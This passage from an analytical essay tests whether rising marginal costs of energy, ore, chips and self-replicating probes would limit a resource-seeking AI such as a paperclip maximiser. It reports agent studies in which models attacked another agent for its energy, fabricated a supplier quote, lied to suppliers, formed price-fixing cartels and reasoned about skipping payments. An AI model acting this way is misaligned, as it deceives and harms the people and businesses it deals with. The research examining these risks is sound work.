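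Total energy production doesn't reveal the energy return on investment (EROI). The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) reports that world energy supply rose 1.7 per cent in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new* reports that the total passed 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules) and that every source, including coal, reached a record. These are gross figures. If the average EROI were 20, and the energy spent on production came out of the total, 600 exajoules would leave 570 for everything else. At an EROI of 5, the same total would leave 480.

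### How people have offset depletion

Simon was confident because he expected scarcity to raise prices, and higher prices to give people a reason to look for more, waste less and find substitutes. Better extraction has probably done much to offset scarcity in copper, given how far ore grades have fallen. Arndt and Philibert (2025) expect this to continue. They think copper mining can keep growing at its recent pace with only a small fall in grade, and that innovation will probably stop the energy used per tonne from rising. They are more worried that mines may not expand fast enough to supply the energy transition.

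Recycling can greatly increase the use people get from a stock. If they recover half of a metal each time they use it, a tonne provides two tonnes' worth of use in total. If they recover 90 per cent, it provides ten. The total is still finite unless they lose nothing, and metal in a bridge isn't available for a wire until someone takes the bridge down. The paperclip maker can recycle only its worn-out machinery, because it wants to have the paperclips and would gain nothing by melting them down to make more.

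Whether an agent can substitute one material for another also depends on its goal. An agent that needs wires can switch from copper to aluminium when copper gets expensive. An agent whose final goal specifies steel paperclips can replace the copper in its motors but not the steel in the clips. Economists who expect people to get around a shortage are usually thinking of materials that people want for their function, but an artificial agent might want a material for its own sake.

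None of this proves that people will always offset depletion. Each past success depended on an invention. Chemists found a cheaper way to treat poor copper ore, but there may not be one for the next grade down. The record also covers only the easier part of the supply curve. Copper miners have never had to work ordinary rock, and past prices can't be used to estimate how much that would cost. An agent better at research than people might offset depletion more successfully than they have, but it would also use up the easier deposits sooner.

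### The waste-heat limit

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, however they produce or use it. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. So using enough power on the surface would heat the planet even if nobody burned fossil fuels.

Human energy use currently heats the Earth very little. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that it adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have emitted. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, which averages 340 over the whole globe, and the Earth reflects about 30 per cent of it. The remaining 238 watts per square metre total about 121,000 terawatts (trillions of watts). World energy supply is 600 exajoules a year, or about 19 terawatts, so the Earth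 absorbs roughly 6,400 times as much power from sunlight as people use.

Steady growth would use up even that margin in a few centuries. If power use starts at P₀ and grows by a fraction a each year, it reaches P after ln(P/P₀)/ln(1 + a) years. In Balbi and Lingam's simplest model, waste heat of Q watts per square metre raises the surface temperature from 288 kelvin (15°C) to 288 × (1 + Q/238)^¼ kelvin. The table combines the two formulas, starting from 19 terawatts. It uses annual growth of 1.7 per cent, the rate in 2025, and 2.3 per cent, which the physicist Tom Murphy chose for a well-known calculation in 2011 because it gives a tenfold increase every century.

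| Effect of waste heat | Power use | Years at 1.7% | Years at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface warms by 6°C | 10,400 TW | 370 | 280 |
| Surface warms by 12°C | 21,500 TW | 420 | 310 |
| Surface warms by 42°C | 88,000 TW | 500 | 370 |
| Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 121,000 TW | 520 | 390 |
| Surface reaches 100°C | 220,000 TW | 560 | 410 |

Balbi and Lingam take the first three temperatures from other research. A rapid 6°C rise might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, 12°C could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals, and at around 42°C the planet might start losing its water. They regard their model as rough and likely to underestimate the warming, since it leaves out changes in the atmosphere. But even a large error in the level of power use at which harm begins would change the date only a little. If machines gave off a tenth as much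 heat for the same work, growth of 2.3 per cent a year would cancel the improvement in about a hundred years.

Solar power warms the Earth less than nuclear or fossil power, because sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway adds no extra heat when a panel turns it into electricity first. The extra warming comes from panels absorbing light that the Earth would otherwise reflect. Balbi and Lingam find that perfectly black panels would cause about 30 per cent of the warming from the same amount of nuclear or fossil power. But the Earth's surface limits how much sunlight an agent could collect there. Murphy calculated on his blog, Do the Math, that, starting from demand of 12 terawatts, panels of 20 per cent efficiency on all the land would meet growing demand for 275 years. Perfect efficiency would add 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add another 55.

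*Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy's account of a dinner conversation reprinted by Resilience, discusses whether technology could beam waste heat away. Murphy answers that waste heat is low-grade energy spread through everything that uses power, and that converting it into high-grade energy such as lasers or radio waves would take more energy and produce more heat.

Murphy calls the extrapolation unrealistic and uses it to show that past growth in energy use can't continue indefinitely, according to UC San Diego Today, his university's news site. Economists have mostly objected to his further claim that economic growth must end too. Noah Smith, an economist who trained in physics, accepts the energy limit but says on his blog, Noahpinion, that a limit 400 years away doesn't contradict economists' "long-term" trends, which cover decades. He also argues that people could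 keep getting richer without using more energy, for example by spending more of their lives in ever better virtual worlds.

The evidence partly supports Smith. In *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), Murphy noted that the world economy grew about as fast as energy use in the first half of the twentieth century. Since then, the economy has grown faster. According to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, energy use has grown sixfold and the economy fourteenfold since the first edition of the Energy Institute's annual review, which reached its 75th edition in 2026. Each unit of energy now supports more than twice as much output. This has slowed the approach to the limit but not stopped it, because total energy use has still risen.

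Smith's answer is also less reassuring about an artificial agent than about people. People may decide that a virtual apple is as good as a real one, but an agent whose goal is to make physical paperclips can't count simulated ones. It can bend its wire more efficiently, though each clip will always take some energy. Murphy argued that energy can't become arbitrarily cheap because someone could then buy all of it. Smith replies that air is vital and cheap, and anyone who tried to buy it all would drive up the price and struggle to resell it at a profit. That is a good reply about speculators, but it doesn't cover an agent that wants to use the energy rather than resell it.

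### What technology can and cannot change

Most of the costs in this section depend heavily on technology, including the cost of mining poor ore. Mines crush all the rock to extract a little metal, so the work rises roughly tenfold when the grade falls tenfold. The minimum energy for separating a metal from rock in which it is evenly mixed is much lower, and rises only with the logarithm of the dilution. For copper at room temperature, each tenfold fall in grade adds about 90 million joules per tonne to that minimum. By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for sunlight, a square metre of land receives that much energy in about nine days. Lifting 179 tonnes of ore one kilometre takes about as much energy as the same square metre receives in half a year. No known machine comes close to the minimum for separation, and no one knows how close one could come.

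Ore grades also can't fall below the concentration in ordinary rock, because miners could use that rock instead. Iron makes up roughly 5 per cent of the Earth's crust, so 20 tonnes of common rock hold a tonne of iron, and copper miners already handle far more ore than that per tonne of metal. Extracting iron from common rock would take more energy than from good ore, because the iron is bound up in tougher minerals. Once miners were using common rock, though, the cost would rise mainly with depth and heat. The cost of the paperclip maker's iron may therefore climb and then level off over a very large amount of further extraction. Whether it levels off above or below the value of a tonne depends on the machinery.

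Better mining can't remove waste heat, but the limit this heat places on power use is higher if machines can run hotter. A hotter planet radiates much more, so in the same simple model, machines that worked at about 250°C could use ten times as much power as the Earth now absorbs from the sun. The heat would start to hinder the agent once it damaged equipment or made computing less efficient, which could be long after it had made the surface unlivable for people.

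The limit also applies to power, the energy used per second, not to the total material an agent eventually processes. An agent held to 10,000 terawatts could keep digging at that power for as long as its energy lasted. Waste heat would slow the depletion of the crust, but an agent that didn't mind waiting would have no reason to leave the last tonne in the ground.

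## What chips, power and money cost AI systems today

Today's AI systems run in data centres, which need chips, memory, buildings and electricity. According to the economist's objection, each further unit of computing power will cost more than the last. A year of high chip or electricity prices is weak evidence for this, because prices also rise whenever buyers want more than existing factories and power stations can supply.

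### Shortages and lasting increases in cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip costs $10,000 to make, including a normal profit, and that existing plants can make a million a year. If AI companies suddenly want two million, they might bid the price up to $30,000. Manufacturers then have a reason to build more plants. Once those open, the price falls back towards $10,000, provided they are as cheap to build and run as the old ones. The supply curve is therefore steep over one year and nearly flat over ten. The cost rises permanently only if the new plants are more expensive, for instance because they need a metal that miners now have to take from poorer ore.

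Grid connections are harder to judge because their costs rise in large steps. A data centre that joins a grid with spare capacity may need little more than a cable and a transformer, while the next one needs a new power line. If the line costs $300 million and can serve ten data centres, a planner who expects to build all ten should count $30 million towards each. Connections can also involve a long wait. Waiting uses up no steel or energy, but a company that is losing customers to a rival would pay a lot to avoid it, while a patient paperclip maker might not mind.

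Memory chips can become scarce because other buyers want them too. If a factory can make memory for either phones or AI systems, AI companies have to pay at least what phone makers would have paid. An agent that controlled the factory and didn't care about phones would not count the forgone phone memory as a loss.

Companies' total spending on data centres is a poor guide to marginal cost, because it doubles whether they buy twice as many chips at the same price or the same number at twice the price. Only the higher price would support the objection, and then only if it lasted after manufacturers had had time to expand production.

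### What a better result costs

There is better evidence that further gains in performance can require more computing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, compares two versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 language model. The smaller version took 7 million processor-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, and the larger took 30.84 million. The larger version scored 2.6 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1.7 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school maths. Each extra point on MMLU therefore took about 9 million processor-hours, more than the smaller version's entire training.

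The value of an extra point on a test varies, however. According to the survey, agents call a model repeatedly, so small errors can compound. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. Raising the success rate per step from 92.4 to 95 per cent raises the chance of finishing the job from 21 to 36 per cent. Another 2.6 points, to 97.6 per cent, raises it to 62 per cent. The second improvement is worth more than the first, which casts some doubt on premise 2 of the objection, that marginal value does not rise as fast as marginal cost.

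Among newer models, higher scores don't always cost more. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 70.5 per cent on a coding test at $17.32 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70 per cent at $8.23. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, the higher-scoring model cost less. Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent for $20,700, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent for $25,100. The models have different designs, so these figures are not points on a single supply curve.

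Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, measures both results and costs in dollars. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) includes the fees a developer would pay the model's provider for each run.

| Model | Average final balance | Provider's fees per run |
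|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

If the simulated dollars were real, a developer who switched from Sol to Astra would pay $706 more in fees and earn $1,087 more, a net gain of $381. Astra earns far less per dollar of fees on average, but the marginal earnings from switching would still exceed the marginal cost. The gain is too small to rely on, since Andon Labs reports a margin of $1,074 either way on Astra's average alone.

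### Dearer inputs and cheaper output

Until Andon Labs tested Sol in September 2026, Astra was the only model on its leaderboard with an average above $12,000. The fee for a run expected to end above $14,000 therefore fell by 87 per cent, from $810 to $104. This is one test, and a provider's fees aren't the same as its costs, but it illustrates how the price of a fixed level of AI capability can fall regardless of chip prices.

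The cost of a task is the hourly price of computing multiplied by the hours the task takes. If the hourly price doubles from $2 to $4, but better software cuts the time from one hour to six minutes, the cost of the task falls from $2 to 40 cents. Whether costs are rising in this case depends on whether one measures the price of computing or the price of finished work.

Cheaper output changes the point at which an agent would stop buying computing power, but it doesn't refute premise 1. Suppose each task is worth $5 to the agent. If an hour of computing used to complete one task and now completes ten, the value of that hour has risen from $5 to $50. The agent would therefore keep buying computing power at prices that would once have stopped it, provided it has plenty more tasks worth $5 each. An agent with a fixed list of tasks would finish them in a tenth of the time and buy less.

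### Agents that gather energy

Premise 4 is that an agent stops acquiring a resource once the next unit costs more than it is worth. Researchers can test whether current AI agents do this by placing a language model in a small simulated world where acquiring something has a price.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move one square and 1 to stay still. It gained 50 by reaching an energy source and died if it ran out of energy. The instructions listed these rules but set no goal. The agents collected two to three times as much energy when given a list of nearby objects' positions as when given a map drawn in text characters.

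In one experiment, most of the energy appeared in two patches, and agents could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them. Once energy was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, agents using GPT-4.1-mini settled down, while those using GPT-4o kept exploring. Moving uses only 1 unit more energy than staying still, so it yields a net gain on average if the chance of landing on a source is better than 1 in 50. The settled agents probably left energy they could have collected for a net gain. They had little use for it once they couldn't reproduce, so they seem to have stopped because they had enough. The energy needed to move never rises, so the experiment can't show how either model would respond if it did.

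A harsher experiment placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials, two Gemini models did so in 50 per cent, and the other five models never did. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7 per cent. They take this to suggest that the original attacks may have reflected a real survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the model was continuing the kind of story the instructions suggested. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials.

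Some of the models complied less often when a task was life-threatening. Told to fetch treasure, GPT-4o complied in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third when the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time in both conditions.

### Agents that choose their own tools

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) comes closer to testing the stopping rule. Its agents complete tasks using up to seven tools for looking up information, each of which has a cost. An agent completed 44 of 67 tasks with all seven tools and 14 with a clearly insufficient set. The researchers then trained a separate program to decide when to stop adding tools. It provided about 4.4 tools on average, and the agent completed 42 tasks, two fewer than with all seven.

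The researchers then gave a language model, qwen-plus, the tools and their costs and let it choose. They concluded that it did not manage its own acquisition under cost pressure. They tried only one prompt, and a better one might have helped. Still, the result suggests that an agent won't necessarily apply the economist's rule just because it has been given the prices.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether AI agents take more than they need. They gave seven leading models a total of 2,800 routine tasks on a Linux computer and compared what each agent took with the minimum the task required. They counted five behaviours as power-seeking, including hoarding resources such as processor time that other programs were using. After correcting for mistakes by the AI judges, they estimated that the combined rate of the five behaviours ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent, depending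 on the model.

Azarm and colleagues chose tasks in which taking more resources would give some advantage but wasn't necessary. The advantage can't have been large in jobs such as creating a user account. The low rates are evidence that current models don't hoard resources whenever they can, but they are weaker evidence about a model with a large, open-ended goal that more computing power would clearly serve.

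### Agents that share a resource

Taking too much of a shared resource now can leave AI systems with too little later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource that grows back, such as the fish in a lake. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes groups of five agents, each deciding privately at the start of every month how much to take. Suppose the lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and the fish that remain double each month up to that limit. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock recovers only to 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, which is too little for a third catch of the same size.

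Agents pay nothing to catch the extra 2 tonnes, and the only downside is that they will have fewer fish later. They might overfish because they don't care about later months or because they fail to work out the consequences. Researchers can use GovSim to help separate these explanations by telling the agents how much each can take without shrinking the stock. If the agents then take less, at least part of the problem was poor foresight.

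Agents can also leave resources unused for reasons other than cost. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report lagged two rounds behind and still listed it as unavailable. In one test, unless the instructions explained that A could recover, two models never tried it in 1,152 decisions.

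Once the agents had evidence that A was working, they crowded onto it. In a later test, nine jobs remained, A could process six and B could process two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused. In all 24 trials in which recovery was also explained, all nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A. They completed six jobs, the most A could handle, and left B idle. Sending seven agents to A and two to B would have completed eight. An agent that expected the others to choose A would have had a two-thirds chance of success at A and a certain success at B.

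The agents had identical instructions and could not see each other's current choices, so the crowding was partly a coordination problem. Giving each agent a different, unexplained number led agents on two of the models to spread out and complete more jobs. But crowding is one way that marginal cost rises with quantity, and Haiku's agents didn't respond to it. A group like this could keep acquiring resources well past the point where doing so was worthwhile.

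### Agents told to make money

Business simulations measure how well models make money over longer periods. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, failed to stock the vending machine, tried to close the business and then complained about the fees it still owed. By February 2026, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 on the second version of the test. Astra has since almost doubled that. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

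Andon Labs finds that the leading models do well partly because they bargain hard or look for cheaper suppliers. GPT-5.1, an older model, bought cans of soda for $2.40. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35, then made up a lower quote to get a rival supplier to go below that price.

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 make the final bank balance the goal, so the benchmark can't show that agents converge on money as an instrumental goal. Each model manages a single machine, so the benchmark also doesn't test where an agent would stop expanding. A model does have to decide when to stop buying drinks, because the run has a fixed end date and unsold stock doesn't count towards the score. It should stop once it can no longer sell them in time, but the final balance doesn't show how well it makes that decision.

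Some models also tried to make money by gaining control over other businesses, which is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predict. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose supplies it controlled. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games against other models. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied, earned the most without the methods that make resource-seeking alarming, at least in this test.

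Models may behave differently when the money is real. In a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, Andon Labs showed Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. The company has also put AI in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that the shop was losing money fast. These losses aren't evidence that the AI manager would stop at modest profits, because an agent that can't yet make a profit hasn't faced that choice.

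## Self-replicating industry and the claim that costs fall

A company that wants more computing power has to buy every chip and pay for every power line. If an agent had a machine that could build copies of itself from local rock and sunlight, it would only have to buy the first one. The best argument against premise 1, that marginal cost rises with the amount an agent holds, relies on machines of this kind.

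### One probe and many sites

Bostrom makes this argument about self-replicating probes (von Neumann probes), which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material found where they arrive. He writes that an agent able to build one could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody lives there, for the one-off cost of building and launching a single successful probe.

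Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe takes 10,000 tonnes of steel to build and launch, and that each asteroid it reaches yields a million tonnes. The paperclip maker sends one probe. At the first asteroid the probe builds two more from local metal, each of those does the same, and after ten generations the agent has 1,023 asteroids. Its home factory built only the first probe. The other 1,022 used about 10 million tonnes of asteroid metal, or 1 per cent of the total yield of about a billion tonnes.

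The marginal cost in this example doesn't fall. The paperclip maker wants clips wherever they are, so steel that goes into a probe at a distant asteroid is steel it could have made into clips. Each new site takes 10,000 tonnes of steel, whether it is the second or the thousandth. But a flat cost well below the value of a site is enough to defeat the objection. Bostrom forecasts that better technology would also lower the cost.

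Bostrom thinks expansion would be worthwhile even for an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use distant matter to build defences around the planet and computers that work out how to run it better. Each extra computer or defence would help less than the last, and he allows that the benefit might fall steeply. As with the paperclip maker's mines, diminishing returns wouldn't stop an agent that uses up only steel to get steel.

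This reasoning holds only if a site yields more material than it takes to reach the next one, the probe can make every part of its copy, and copying errors stay correctable. The first condition can be met even if most probes are lost. If only one in 40 arrives safely, reaching a new asteroid takes 400,000 tonnes of steel and still leaves 600,000. At one in 100 the agent breaks even, and if fewer arrive, expansion uses more steel than it yields. Whether a real machine could meet the three conditions depends largely on how big it has to be.

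### Armstrong and Sandberg's energy budget

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send such probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is at all likely. They assume that over the next few thousand years people will learn to do anything that nature does and to automate any task that a person can perform.

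They estimate that the replicator, the part that copies itself, could weigh 30 grams, including an AI and manipulator arms. They base this on the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas that needed 500 years to copy itself.

The energy comes from the Sun. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and generators in orbit. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface, and the first collectors would power the mining for the next ones. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected energy reaches the mine, that a tenth of this goes to lifting material off the planet, and that turning material into working collectors takes five years. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes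 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

Launchers in space would then fire the probes, which carry only the rockets they need to slow down.

| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
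| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to collect the energy, 30 g replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Time to collect the energy, 500 t replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The times are calculated as if all the swarm's power went into the launches. Two fusion-powered probes carry about as much energy as the world now uses in three years, so reaching a galaxy would take very little energy by the standards of an agent that had already taken Mercury apart. On arrival, each replicator would build its own swarm and send probes to the stars around it. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations would be enough to reach nearly every star.

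Distance adds little to the cost, because a probe coasts most of the way and a longer trip mainly means a longer wait. But a longer trip also raises the risk that a speck of dust will destroy the probe. To expect one arrival, an agent must launch e^(dAρ) probes, where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous particles. At 99 per cent of light speed, this is about 31 probes for the farthest reachable galaxies, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40, but only five or six for galaxies half as far away. The cost of a galaxy therefore rises exponentially with distance, much as premise 1 requires, but the expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach before the cost approaches their value.

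Faster probes have to be much heavier. A fusion-powered probe that has to slow a 30-gram replicator from 80 per cent of light speed weighs about 14 tonnes, and one that has to slow it from 99 per cent would weigh over a billion tonnes. An agent willing to travel slowly could avoid nearly all of this mass.

Armstrong and Sandberg checked that the plan is compatible with known physics, which is easier than showing that anyone could carry it out. They say their claim to be conservative may be weakest for the fission rocket, because a small loss of efficiency would greatly reduce its ability to slow down. The acorn shows that a small object can grow into a large one that makes copies, but this supports the plan less than it seems to, because an oak doesn't make rockets or computers, and it starts in soil that other organisms have prepared.

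By one calculation, a civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of 2.6 million galaxies. None appears to have done so. This is perhaps some evidence that self-replicating probes are harder to build than the calculation suggests, but we would also expect no arrivals if intelligent life were extremely rare.

### Making every part

The launch energy is proportional to the replicator's mass, so the 500-tonne version takes centuries and the 30-gram version takes hours. The mass depends on how much equipment the replicator needs for what engineers call parts closure, the ability to make all its own parts from local material. If parts closure took a million tonnes of machinery, the fission launches would use nearly two million years of the Sun's collected energy.

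Computer chips are probably the hardest part to make. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objected to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, described earlier, partly because an AI depends on hardware that it can't replace by itself. If a processor breaks, someone has to make, ship and install a new one, and each step depends on a global supply chain. Neyer worked on data-centre reliability at Google and reports that it is very hard to get a robot even to re-seat optical cables reliably. People are already good at such work, repair themselves and run on about 90 watts, so he thinks an AI would do better to look after them than to replace them. He suggests that a sign of change would be a sealed data centre that repairs itself using only discarded electronics supplied from outside.

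Richard Ngo replied that this is a good argument against suddenly killing everyone but not against gradually automating their jobs. Another reader, Donald Hobson, thought an AI would quickly end its dependence on human-made chips. A third, Aaro Salosensaari, objected that being able to "easily imagine" solving the problem is not a solution. An AI that tried to run chip production with a slightly wrong model of the economy might wreck the chip supply it depended on.

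Ngo seems right about the direction of change, and human labour seems unlikely to stay the cheapest option forever. But until the automation is complete, Neyer's argument counts against Bostrom's claim of a one-off cost, because an agent can't send people and their factories along with each probe.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI system would need to maintain itself without people, including chip factories, a supply of spare parts and self-replication. It concludes that developing them all could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably. The list is more useful than the forecast, because Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking chatbots, and the forecast therefore summarizes answers that language models gave in 2024. He also used ChatGPT to help draw up the list.

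A machine might also be able to make only nearly all of its parts. Suppose the 10,000-tonne probe can build everything except 10 tonnes of chips. The paperclip maker's home factory then has to supply every asteroid, so its cost is no longer one-off. For 1,022 copies, it would send about 10,220 tonnes of chips, roughly the mass of one more probe. Missing parts are therefore a small burden if they are light and the sites are close. But a replicator that reaches another galaxy without a vital part could wait billions of years for a delivery, so the plan to reach other galaxies needs complete closure or a large stock of spares.

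### Keeping the copies accurate

If one copy in a hundred has a serious fault that its descendants inherit, 97 per cent of lines are still free of serious faults after three generations, but only about one in 23,000 is after a thousand. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs few generations because each site sends out many probes. A long chain of short hops would be much more vulnerable to errors.

Storage for spare copies of the blueprint is unlikely to be a problem. DNA holds about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect the AI and its designs to need no more than a few grams. Checking the copies against each other is harder. Neyer imagines two versions of an AI that disagree about which of them is damaged. Hobson proposes using three versions and letting the majority decide. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 per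 cent of the time, but voting can't correct a flaw that all three inherited from the original design.

### Factories that build factories on Earth

On Earth, a self-replicating machine could be as large as a whole industrial economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast such an economy could copy itself if AI could do all the work people now do and no other technology improved. Today it makes little sense to build more factories than workers can run, but an economy that can manufacture its own workers can put most of its output into more factories and robots.

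Binder calculates the growth rate from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. With a single industry, the method reduces to

g = (1 − a − d) / b.

Here, for each dollar of annual output, a is the value of the inputs used up, d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and b is the value of the equipment needed. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the industry can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year and double in about ten months. Binder makes the same calculation for about 400 industries at once.

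He estimates that the economy could double roughly every year. He gives the details in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he describes the result as in line with several earlier estimates that assume full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar's in *The Industrial Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025. Construction delays and setting aside part of the output for people to consume both lengthen the doubling time. When he includes both and assumes that mining and energy need twice as much equipment, he gets about 2.2 years.

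Binder also tests the economist's main worry by raising the equipment that mines and wells need per unit of output. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times for an economy whose factories run around the clock, before accounting for delays or consumption.

| Equipment per unit of mining output | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | All mining, including oil and gas |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.88 years | 0.88 years |
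| 2 times | 0.88 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 times | 0.89 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 times | 0.90 years | 2.2 years |
| 20 times | 0.92 years | 4.2 years |

Even a twentyfold rise in the equipment needed to mine copper and the metals grouped with it hardly slows growth. Binder explains elsewhere that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so large increases in its cost matter little. That is fair for metals, but the last column shows that it is too relaxed about oil and gas. He does acknowledge that building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the world's oil. If the economy switched to nuclear power or to solar power with batteries, it would double in about a year and a half. (Binder conceded to a reader that the four hours of battery storage in his solar figure is too little.)

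Copper could also become far more than 20 times as expensive. In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would be mining ore with about 0.15 per cent copper. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals instead of forming grains that a mill can separate, and the energy needed per tonne may jump by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Binder argues that aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Iron, the metal a paperclip maker would need, has no such barrier, and he expects the equipment needed per tonne to rise by at most 40 per cent in an economy ten times as large.

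Some readers thought chips would run short first, because the machines that print the most advanced ones are hard to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that it could compensate for long lead times by building more plants. This only partly answers the objection, because a component can be a tiny share of total cost and still limit production if it has no substitute. Binder admits that such a component could be hidden inside one of his larger industries. Humanoid robots already depend on one, a type of gear called a high-precision reducer. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, the supply of these gears limits production to about 500,000 robots a year. That is still 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond.

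The existing economy would have to build the first automated factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models investors who invest a share of total output in an automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. The size of their investment affects how soon the sector becomes large, but not how fast it eventually grows. Binder expects the economy as a whole to take several years to double for the first time, because robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce today.

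Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since an economy that doubled every month would need people who wanted a car every other day. Someone replied that if settlers built automated factories on an alien planet, it would make no difference whether the local animals wanted the products. The question is a good one for people running an economy, but a paperclip maker doesn't need other buyers because it uses what it produces.

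Growth this fast would soon reach the Earth's limits. After 12 to 13 doublings of today's power use, waste heat would equal the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. If power use doubled every year along with output, that would take about 13 years, compared with 390 years at 2.3 per cent growth.

### When growth by copying fades

Binder's model can't show when growth would end, because doubling every input in it always doubles output. Depletion comes in only as a cost increase that he chooses beforehand. The AK model, a standard tool in the economics of growth, makes it easier to see what happens when this assumption fails. Let K be the stock of machines, including robots and computers, and A the level of technology. Output is

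Y = A × K^α.

If the exponent α is 1, output is A times K, which gives the model its name. Each new machine adds as much as the last, and growth continues at a steady rate. If α is below 1, each new machine adds less because something else, such as ore, land or sunlight, is in fixed supply. Growth then fades unless technology improves.

Suppose an automated industry starts with one unit of machines, makes 0.9 units of new ones a year and loses a tenth of its stock to wear. If it reinvests everything, it grows by 80 per cent a year at first, whatever the exponent α. An extra unit of machines adds α × A × K^(α−1) to yearly output, where K is the stock of machines and A is 0.9, and takes 0.1 units a year to maintain. An agent that weighed these two amounts, and valued later output as much as present output, would stop adding machines when they were equal.

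| Exponent α | Yearly growth with 10 times the machines | Where another machine stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | never |
| 0.9 | 61% | about 1.2 billion times the starting stock |
| 0.7 | 35% | about 460 times |
| 0.5 | 18% | about 20 times |

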